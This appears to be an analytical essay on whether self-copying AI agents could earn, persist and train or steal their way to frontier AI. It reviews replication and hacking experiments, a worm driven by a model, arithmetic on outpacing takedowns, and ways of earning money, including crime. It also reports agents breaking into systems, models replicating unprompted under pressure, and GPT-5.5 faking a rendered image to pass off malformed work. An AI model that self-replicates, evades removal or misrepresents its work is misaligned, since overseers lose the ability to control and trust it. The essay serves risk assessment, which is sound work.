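# Could weak, self-copying AI agents build or steal their way to frontier-level AI?

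## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using an AI model to choose each step and then carrying it out on a computer. Most agents work for someone who pays for the machines they run on and can switch them off. Since 2023, researchers have studied what might happen if agents began copying themselves onto other machines with nobody in charge. Such agents might remain a nuisance, as computer viruses mostly have. Some researchers fear something worse, that fairly weak agents could gather money, hardware and human helpers and then train, improve or steal a far stronger model. This matters for policy because much safety work focuses on guarding the strongest models, while weak agents could start from models that nobody guards.

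Incidents in 2026 gave the idea a wider audience. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that in July, models OpenAI was testing got out onto the open internet and used stolen login details to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be six to twelve months away. Sceptics pointed out that the agents in such incidents were pursuing goals that humans had set, and the computing professor Vishal Misra blamed lax security in the test environments.

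None of this amounts to a self-sustaining population of agents. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment as things AI systems have already done, and describes full escape as still hypothetical in October 2026. The argument about self-copying agents assumes that agents have already fully escaped or that someone has deliberately released them.

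### Five premises

A *population*, in this context, is a set of AI agents that copy themselves and run with no human or organisation in control of them. A *weak agent* is clearly less capable than the best models of the day but can still do useful work on a computer. The argument then goes like this:

1. Weak agents can persist: they start new copies at least as fast as people shut the old ones down.
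2. They earn more than they cost to run.
3. They turn the surplus into hardware and into human help. A person who does for the population what it cannot do itself, knowingly or not, is an *accomplice*.
4. Hardware and help buy a stronger model.
5. The stronger model repeats the cycle, faster.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Agents might survive for years on stolen computing time without ever turning a profit. They might turn a profit but find nobody willing to sell them chips in quantity, or get the chips and waste them on a failed training run. The fifth premise fails if the cost of each improvement rises faster than the income from the previous one.

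Someone who finds each of the five premises fairly convincing might give each a 70% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For that chance to reach 50%, each premise would need a probability of about 87%.

The five premises are probably not independent, though. Agents skilled enough to earn a living are likely to be skilled enough to stay running, so success at one step should raise the odds at the next. If the premises were either all true or all false, the chain would hold 70% of the time. Each probability in the multiplication should therefore be the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have succeeded*. A population that steals a strong model early on may also be able to skip most of the earning and buying. And there could be more than one population. A later one may succeed if the first failed through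 bad luck, but not if the first failed because agents cannot get chips. So the 17% illustrates how quickly confidence falls as an argument gains steps, but it is a poor estimate of the actual risk.

Even if one of the five premises is false, the agents could still do harm. Large numbers of weak agents could run extortion schemes or pay people to commit crimes without ever improving. The premises concern only whether a population of weak agents can become strong.

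### Weights, training and agents

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Together, the weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model.

*Training* is the process that produces or changes the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result. It includes *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data. *Distillation*, a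 related technique, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

*Inference* means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or choose an agent's next action. A population of agents needs only inference to keep operating, and the copies can run on separate machines with little communication between them. Pre-training a large model normally requires a great many chips working closely together, although engineers have made some progress with *distributed training*, which connects machines in many places over ordinary internet links.

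Analysts usually measure a training run by its total *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and real training might use 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 100,000 H100s about a month. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mix of chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

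A *developer* is a company or laboratory that lawfully trains *frontier models*, the most capable models existing at a given time. Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download. Users can run and modify such models in unrestricted ways, according to the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that open-weight models "cannot be retroactively closed". It also distinguishes them from fully open models, because most releases leave out the training data and the software pipeline that produced the weights. A population that downloads an open-weight model can therefore run and fine-tune it, but would have to work out for itself how to train a better one from scratch.

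To turn a model into an agent, programmers add *scaffolding*, ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a record of events so far. The model writes out the next action, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. Better scaffolding can make an agent more capable without changing the model's weights. The program need not have desires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines agency purely by behaviour, as steering outcomes consistently towards a target despite obstacles, and the argument about populations requires only agency in this sense.

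### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The technical literature on self-copying agents mostly goes back to one report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was then called ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term *autonomous replication and adaptation*, or ARA. By their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

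- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing power;
- set up working copies of its weights and scaffolding on further machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The METR team deliberately left escaping from a developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked or stolen the weights, in which case the agent has nothing to escape from. Their aim was to measure what agents could do, so they built four and tested them on twelve tasks easier than full ARA. These 2023 agents managed only the easiest tasks. The threshold mattered to the team because a system that passed it might have years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which would make it much harder to say what the system could not do.

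The argument about stronger models first appears in that passage, as the last item in a list. The copies could spend money to multiply, speed up their computations, fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolding and "possibly train more advanced successors". Kinniment and colleagues did not work out what such a successor would cost or where the chips would come from.

Others have since broadened the term. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that Anthropic's interpretation of ARA puts more weight on exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving humans. Grey and Segerie describe a replicating system that also resists shutdown "while continuously improving its capabilities". They expect a kind of natural selection, in which copies that hide or earn better replace the rest. That seems plausible, but selection can only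 work on differences between copies, and copies of one model differ in their instructions, their scaffolding and perhaps some fine-tuning. Selection could well make the copies better at hiding and earning. It is much harder to see how it could produce what a months-long pre-training run does, which is closer to what the fourth premise needs.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, have given the first two premises a more exact form. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating cost:

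E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of inference, outside tools, rented computing and storage, payment fees, and work that the agent has to redo after a failure. A lineage of agents persists when λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new working copies appear faster than people remove old ones. Qu and colleagues arrange these conditions into four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a single host. At the third, it survives by replicating. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, though even this level does not require a stronger model.

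Agents would also have to do more than break even to pay for training a frontier-level system. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent rents a chip for $1 an hour, or $24 a day, and earns $30 a day, leaving a surplus of $6. A hundred thousand such agents would clear about $219 million a year. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so thin margins could in theory add up to enough. But a population that spends its surplus on more copies has nothing left for training. The money would also have to be pooled. If every copy holds its own wallet, as in one of the arrangements that Qu and colleagues consider, a hundred thousand agents must agree to fund a common project. A shared wallet removes the need for agreement, but whoever controls it can stop the growth by withdrawing the funds.

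The Rogue Replication Timeline, an unofficial offshoot of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, illustrates how the steps might fit together. It imagines about 100,000 uncontrolled agents at work by November 2026, most of them launched by people who gave them some starting money and told them to earn more. The agents buy computing power and multiply, but they can improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better scaffolding, and they stay well behind the leading companies. In early 2027, someone at a cloud provider copies the weights of a much stronger model from rented machines and sells access to it, and most of the agents soon run on that model. The scenario is fiction, and its 2026 dates proved too early. But even though it assumes that the agents survive, earn money and multiply quickly, it does not have them reach that level by training a model themselves.

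### Three goals and three routes

"Frontier-level AI" is ambiguous because the frontier moves. It can mean the level of the best model today (December 2026), the level of the best model on the day the population arrives, or a level beyond any developer's.

Today's level is the easiest of these to reach, and it gets easier with time whether or not the population does anything. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in only a few months. If that continues, a population could reach today's level by waiting for a release and downloading it, provided it had hardware good enough to run it. By then everyone else would have the same model, including the people trying to shut the population down. Reaching a fixed level still matters for harms that depend on absolute ability, such as the design of biological weapons, which Kinniment and colleagues mention.

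A population that starts behind must improve faster than the developers to match the best model that exists when it arrives. If it started a year behind and improved one and a half times as fast, it would catch up in two years. People who worry about populations and people who don't disagree mainly about whether one could ever improve faster than companies with far more chips. Developers also use some models internally before releasing them, so a population that matched the best public model might still trail the best one in existence.

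Overtaking the frontier is harder still, because there is no better model left to copy. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a stronger teacher.

A population could try to get a stronger model by three routes. Training from scratch depends on all five premises, since it takes the most money and chips, but in principle it could serve any of the goals. Improving an open-weight model starts from free weights and needs far less computing, so it depends less on the earning and buying premises. The doubt is instead about how much ability fine-tuning and distillation can add to a model that somebody else designed. Stealing weights could avoid most of the spending on training. The population would match the stolen model on the day of the theft, but the developers would go on improving theirs. The population would also still need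 hardware to run the model, and the copies attempting the theft would be weak agents up against some of the best-resourced companies in the world.

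## How well AI agents can already copy themselves and stay running

The argument's first premise is that weak agents can persist because they make new copies faster than people can remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown in Qu and colleagues' notation). Since 2025, researchers have tested how well agents can copy themselves in increasingly demanding experiments, but they have barely tested how fast people could remove the copies.

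### Testing the skills one at a time

METR's team used twelve tasks in 2023. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much larger set. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) splits autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from wherever its owner keeps them, setting up on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. The institute tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

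The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies a new client's identity, and to set up agents robust enough to keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the remaining gaps might soon close, especially with human help.

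The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The scoring was lenient, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in only 7% of tries will pass about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%). That leniency seems fair for copying, since a population of thousands can survive many failures, but it is much less fair for staying running, where a single mistake can end a deployment.

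RepliBench also scored each skill separately, but an agent would need to combine them to copy itself. As with the five premises, the chances multiply, so an agent that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time will complete all ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower test from November 2026, in which models had to write code that would let a language model replicate. Writing that code is only one part of what an agent must do to copy itself and stay running. A model succeeded if its code produced a copy and that copy produced another. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with between 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). None of eighteen small models, run in compressed form on local machines, produced working code.

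### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In the earlier study *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a 32B model copied itself in 70% of tries, but it already had access to the destination machine. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether agents could gain that access themselves in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put an agent on one machine and a website with deliberate security flaws on another. They told the agent to break into the second machine and set up a working copy of a model there, along with its scaffolding. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a request.

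| Model | Weights | Runs, leaving out refusals | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | closed | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open | 31 | 13% |
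| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 48 | 33% |

The share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% with Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The later models were better at transferring very large files and getting unfamiliar software to start. Better hacking does not explain the rise, because Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It transferred the weights in only eight of those runs and got a working copy running in two.

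The 81% figure is for installing a different model. Closed models run on their developers' servers and cannot send their own weights anywhere, so the Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. When an Opus 4.6 agent succeeds, the new agent runs on Qwen, which had a success rate of 19%. The relevant figures for a population of self-copying agents are those for models that copied themselves, and the highest of these was 33%.

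The percentages also leave out refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Counting refusals as failures lowers their success rates to 7% and 15%. Refusals may offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could copy themselves. When they started a Qwen3.5-122B copy against a new target with a different flaw, it succeeded in 9% of runs, and a copy of that copy succeeded in 6%. In a separate demonstration, they rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single instruction. Without further human input, the model copied itself to the other three machines in turn, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team stopped the chain there, while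 the last copy was still working. This single chain shows that such copying is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Even a 6% success rate would be enough for fast growth if copies never ran out of equally easy targets, because a copy making one attempt an hour would produce more than one successor a day. In practice they would run out. Each target in the experiment had one simple flaw and none of the usual layers of defence, and an agent that exploited the flaw would come across login details. The agent also knew which machine to attack, and that machine had the expensive chips needed to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and properly equipped, but they did not test this.

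The agents in these runs were also following instructions. According to Air and colleagues, the UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other experiments have produced unprompted attempts, mostly in situations researchers had designed to provoke them. In one 2025 experiment, over half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. How often models would try to replicate unprompted matters a great deal for predicting accidental escapes, but less for the argument about populations, which also covers agents that someone releases on purpose.

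### A worm that runs on the machines it infects

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm locked up hundreds of thousands of systems within days, including many in Britain's National Health Service. Such worms exploit a fixed list of software flaws, so they stop spreading once people patch those flaws.

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team mostly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, described a worm without a fixed list in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It used an open-weight model, small enough to run on one AI chip, to work out a separate plan for each machine it encountered. Infected machines with a suitable chip ran their own copy of the model, and weaker ones, including household-type devices, sent their queries to those machines. The worm therefore needed no account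 with an AI company and no paid hardware.

The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common real-world flaws. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. This makes patching a less effective defence, because many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch.

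Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, breaks the result into steps, with success rates of roughly 80% for finding flaws, 53% for exploiting them and 88% for copying, the last with some ready-made helper tools. Palisade found the reverse pattern, with most agents getting in easily and then failing at the installation. Much of the difference probably comes from the software that the researchers wrote around the model, known as scaffolding. Guan and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that small models already decide well enough and mostly lack knowledge, which good scaffolding can supply. So a "weak" model may be much more capable once a skilled person has built its tools. The experiment did not test whether a population of agents could build such tools for itself.

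The team deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, so a real attacker could do better in that respect. But the researchers had also planted the flaws it exploited, which may have made the test easier than a real attack. David Lie, a professor at Toronto who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

### Small models on cheap devices

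Palisade's copies needed data-centre chips, and Guan's worm needed some machines with their own chip. Agents that could run on televisions and ovens would be able to spread to far more machines. Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026) that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on such devices.

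In one experiment, a 9B model was asked to get inference running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the 9B model was installing a different small model, and the hardware ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a powerful gaming card.

The researchers also let the 9B model leave notes for later copies of itself. 华尔街见闻 reports that the model's success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The model improved without retraining, which is a modest but real case of the "adaptation" in autonomous replication and adaptation. Offering it advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, apparently because the small model did not know what to ask.

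*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the researchers split a 26B model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so an agent would need over 20 minutes to write a 500-token step. The researchers divided up and installed the model themselves, so the experiment showed only that the boxes could run it.

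The closest thing to full replication was an experiment on eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one machine and left it to spread to the others. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

Two features of that test limit what we can conclude from it. First, the machines had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Second, GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices it was infecting, so it ran on a separate server and installed an 8B model on each machine. The 8B model was too weak to spread itself, so switching off the server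 would have stopped the growth.

Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close. They roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one with 30B parameters or fewer should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Palisade's results suggest this is plausible, since Qwen3.6-27B had copied its own weights from server to server by May. But it ran on data-centre chips and had a helper agent to take over the installation. No single TV box can hold a 27B model, and the results in *Self-Replicating Language Models* give no sign that much smaller models are capable enough yet.

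Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a 1B model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, the same as each of the TV boxes. He gave it a list of three controllable devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one person's informal experiment, but anyone who has used a model of that size will recognise the behaviour. Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026).

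### The reply from security experts

Several specialists think the experiments have made the danger look closer than it is. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the Anthropic researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly instructed to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, and he argued that it still didn't demonstrate what its headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv made similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school instead took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds.

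Kurtzer is right that these agents were not acting on their own initiative. That counts against any claim that AI is about to go rogue by itself, but the argument about populations doesn't depend on that claim. The missing password is a bigger problem for the argument, because a population has to get into machines that somebody has at least tried to lock. Agents have broken into real systems, for instance at Hugging Face in July 2026, but those agents used OpenAI's own models, not models small enough to run on a television.

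Another objection is that a full language model is much larger than an ordinary worm. Watkins, one of the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argued that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. He also considered it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate at all, given the resources it needs.

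The objection that transferring a model's weights would be noticed seems strong for frontier models and weaker for small ones. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB. Air and colleagues reply that transfers of that size are routine wherever people work with AI, which is also where the suitable chips are. An 8B model is only several gigabytes, though even that much traffic from a TV box in a home would stand out to an internet provider that was looking for it. The models that are easiest to move are also the least able to copy themselves, so the populations in the argument would need models small enough to move easily but capable enough to do the copying. The range of such models is probably widening as smaller models improve.

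### Staying running for months

Palisade's chain of copies lasted under three hours, and the worm was given seven days. A population of agents would need to last for months to save money, buy hardware and train a model, and there is little evidence on whether it could. Over that time, owners would restart, update and discard their machines, accounts would expire, and an engineer might find the agents while investigating a customer's complaint about a slow server. RepliBench tried to measure persistence, and it was one of the areas in which the 2025 models did badly. Models have improved a lot since, but none of the published experiments covered here tests them against security staff who know about them and are trying to remove them.

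Some arithmetic shows what would matter. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double every few days. Take three days as an example, and suppose at first that nobody removes anything. Each copy then makes new ones at a rate of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day. If defenders remove copies at a rate λ_takedown, the population N changes as

dN/dt = (0.23 − λ_takedown) × N

and it shrinks once λ_takedown exceeds 0.23 a day, which means that the average copy survives for less than 4.3 days. Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. If copies lasted 10 days on average, the population would still grow, doubling about every 5.3 days.

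Neither the copying rate nor the removal rate would stay fixed. Agents would break into the easiest machines first, so copying should slow as those run out. Even on a network full of planted flaws, the worm of Guan and colleagues had not copied itself to over a third of the machines after a week. Removal should get faster, because defenders who have examined one infected machine know what to look for on the others. The 10-day figure also describes intruders in general, many of whom try to avoid notice, and a copy that keeps an AI chip busy all day is easier to notice. Hardly anyone monitors household devices, so a copy on a TV box might go unnoticed for far longer, but it would have very little computing power to use.

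The agents have some advantages over defenders. Guan and colleagues point out that patching one flaw leaves an adaptive worm free to look for another. In Palisade's runs, copies set themselves up in different ways, which makes it harder to write a single rule that catches them all. Defenders also have to find every copy, since a few survivors could start again. But defenders can use the same models, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws before an attacker arrives. Britain has also already banned weak default passwords on household devices. Nobody knows yet whether the agents or the defenders have the greater advantage, and that may change with each generation of models.

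A population of a few thousand copies could also survive while losing its machines every week, but it could hardly keep a training run going. Training needs machines that stay available, and the agents might do better to rent them. A cloud company has no reason to evict a customer that pays on time and draws no complaints. To rent, the agents would need enough income to pay the bill every month, and either an identity that passes the checks the RepliBench models failed or a person willing to lend them one.

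## Earning money to pay for growth

How fast a population on rented chips can grow depends on how much its copies earn beyond the rent.

### From break-even to doubling

The break-even formula in Qu and colleagues covers running costs but leaves out money that agents earn and then lose, for instance when a payment company freezes an account or police seize a wallet. Let r be a copy's income per hour, f the share of that income it loses in this way, and c the hourly price of its hardware. The surplus per hour is

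s = r(1 − f) − c

and the copy pays for itself only if s is above zero.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price of renting one H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. An H100 has enough memory for a 27B model like the one that copied itself between four countries in Palisade's demonstration. If a copy renting one H100 loses a tenth of its income, it must earn about $3.28 an hour ($2.95 ÷ 0.9), or roughly $28,700 a year, to break even.

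The speed of growth depends on what it costs to start another copy. Suppose the cloud company asks a new customer for a deposit (K) of one month's rent, or $2,124. If a population spends its whole surplus on new copies and nobody shuts any copies down, it doubles every K × ln 2 ÷ s hours, where s is the hourly surplus per copy in dollars.

| Income per hour | Surplus per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
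| $3.28 | $0 | never |
| $3.50 | $0.20 | 307 days |
| $4 | $0.65 | 94 days |
| $5 | $1.55 | 40 days |
| $10 | $6.05 | 10 days |

Near the break-even point, small changes in price have a large effect on how fast the population grows. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A customer with no history and no bargaining power would probably pay close to the advertised price. At $3.53, a copy earning $4 an hour keeps seven cents, and the population takes almost three years to double.

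Shutdowns make the condition much harder to meet, and how much each copy must earn depends largely on how long copies stay running. If the average copy lasts 10 days and loses its deposit when it is shut down, each copy must earn about $13.10 an hour, including a surplus of $8.85 to replace the population's losses. If the average copy lasts 100 days, $4.26 an hour is enough.

Some populations would have lower costs. Several agents can share a chip if the model is small. Qu and colleagues cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run. Copies on hacked machines pay no rent, so any income is surplus. But they would probably lose their machines sooner, and the household devices that are easiest to take over are too slow to do much paid work.

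### Freelance work

The most direct evidence on what agents could earn lawfully comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed, such as ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in late 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

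Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average value of a project at $632.60. If Fable 5 took projects at random and clients paid in full for acceptable work, it would earn very roughly $100 per attempt (0.158 × $632.60). Opus 4.8 would earn about $53 and GPT-5.5 about $40. The testers capped spending per attempt at $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. They set the caps high enough that most attempts cost less, so some of these agents may already cover their costs.

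That estimate could be too high, because a few large projects raise the average. Half the projects were worth $200 or less, and at $200 each Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt. The index also leaves out finding and talking to clients. Five failures for every success would soon ruin a freelancer's ratings, and some of the failures look like cheating. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed.

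However, Scale Labs found that the early successes clustered in a few kinds of work, including sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that took only those jobs could do better than its average score.

All three of these models were at or near the frontier in mid-2026, but the argument is about weak agents. An agent at the 2.5% level would earn about $16 per attempt, and the testers at that time allowed $30. Even the strongest models fall short in some ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

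### Shops and start-ups

An agent that runs a business doesn't need a client to approve each piece of work, but it has to find customers and manage money for months. Andon Labs, which tests AI-run businesses, first measured this in simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. Even if all of Astra's balance were profit, it would come to $1.77 an hour, less than the rent on one H100.

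Andon Labs also put a real vending machine in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese news account, reports that the first agent gave stock away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body. Results improved with better models, and by the end of 2025 the best of them could run the machine at a profit. This is probably the clearest case so far of an agent making money from an ordinary business. But Andon Labs had supplied the machine and the site, and nobody was trying to shut the business down.

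Larger businesses have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of rent and human wages. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the agent cost at least as much as the café took in.

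Customers can also exploit an agent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. In the break-even formula, such losses have the same effect as a frozen account. They could be worse for a population of copies, since a trick that works on one is likely to work on the rest.

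Andon Labs' latest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, comes closer to what a population would have to do, because agents think up their own businesses and sell to real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that they also had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. They could not contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours and could not sell anything that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

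After 77 hours, all 15 AI-run businesses had lost money, with 12 sales in total worth roughly $700, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Claude made 11 of the 12 sales but still lost an average of $203 per business. Its worst result was a same-day printer of funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and made no sales. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

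The test does not show that agents can't build a business, since few human start-ups turn a profit in three days either. The ban on uninvited messages also ruled out an obvious way to find customers. But these were some of the strongest models in the world, and they started with money and a working bank account. A population of weak agents would be less capable, have less money, and might need a person to open an account for it.

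Qu and colleagues accept that no agent yet supports itself over long periods, and they note that researchers seldom measure income and running costs together. But they argue that an agent need not be good at everything or earn all the time, since one profitable niche could be enough. Project Vend gives that argument some support. In their other, less encouraging example, one developer's agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is about ten cents a post, or $1.19 an hour.

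### Agents with their own wallets

Cryptocurrency removes part of the banking problem. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, and nobody has to prove their identity to create a wallet. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list this among the features that matter for AI, along with irreversible payments. They add that the industry has shown that agents can pay in cryptocurrency, but has not yet shown with numbers that it serves them better than ordinary payment systems. Irreversible payments also mean that an agent cannot recover money that someone tricks it into sending.

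A few agents already have crypto wallets. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account, which a BBC headline called a "crypto millionaire". Another project, Spore.fun, lets agents with wallets compete and reproduce. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents have a single source of income, usually issuing memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mainly on publicity. The thousandth strange chatbot would struggle to attract as many speculators as the first, so Truth Terminal's fortune is a poor guide to what an average copy in a large population would earn.

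### The size of criminal markets

Unlawful income could be larger. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may discover that illicit work pays better, even if nobody designed it to break the law. A population of agents could earn no more this way than the total that criminals take each year.

Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims worldwide paid about $814 million that year to attackers using ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays. In a single theft in February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, nearly twice the 2024 ransomware total.

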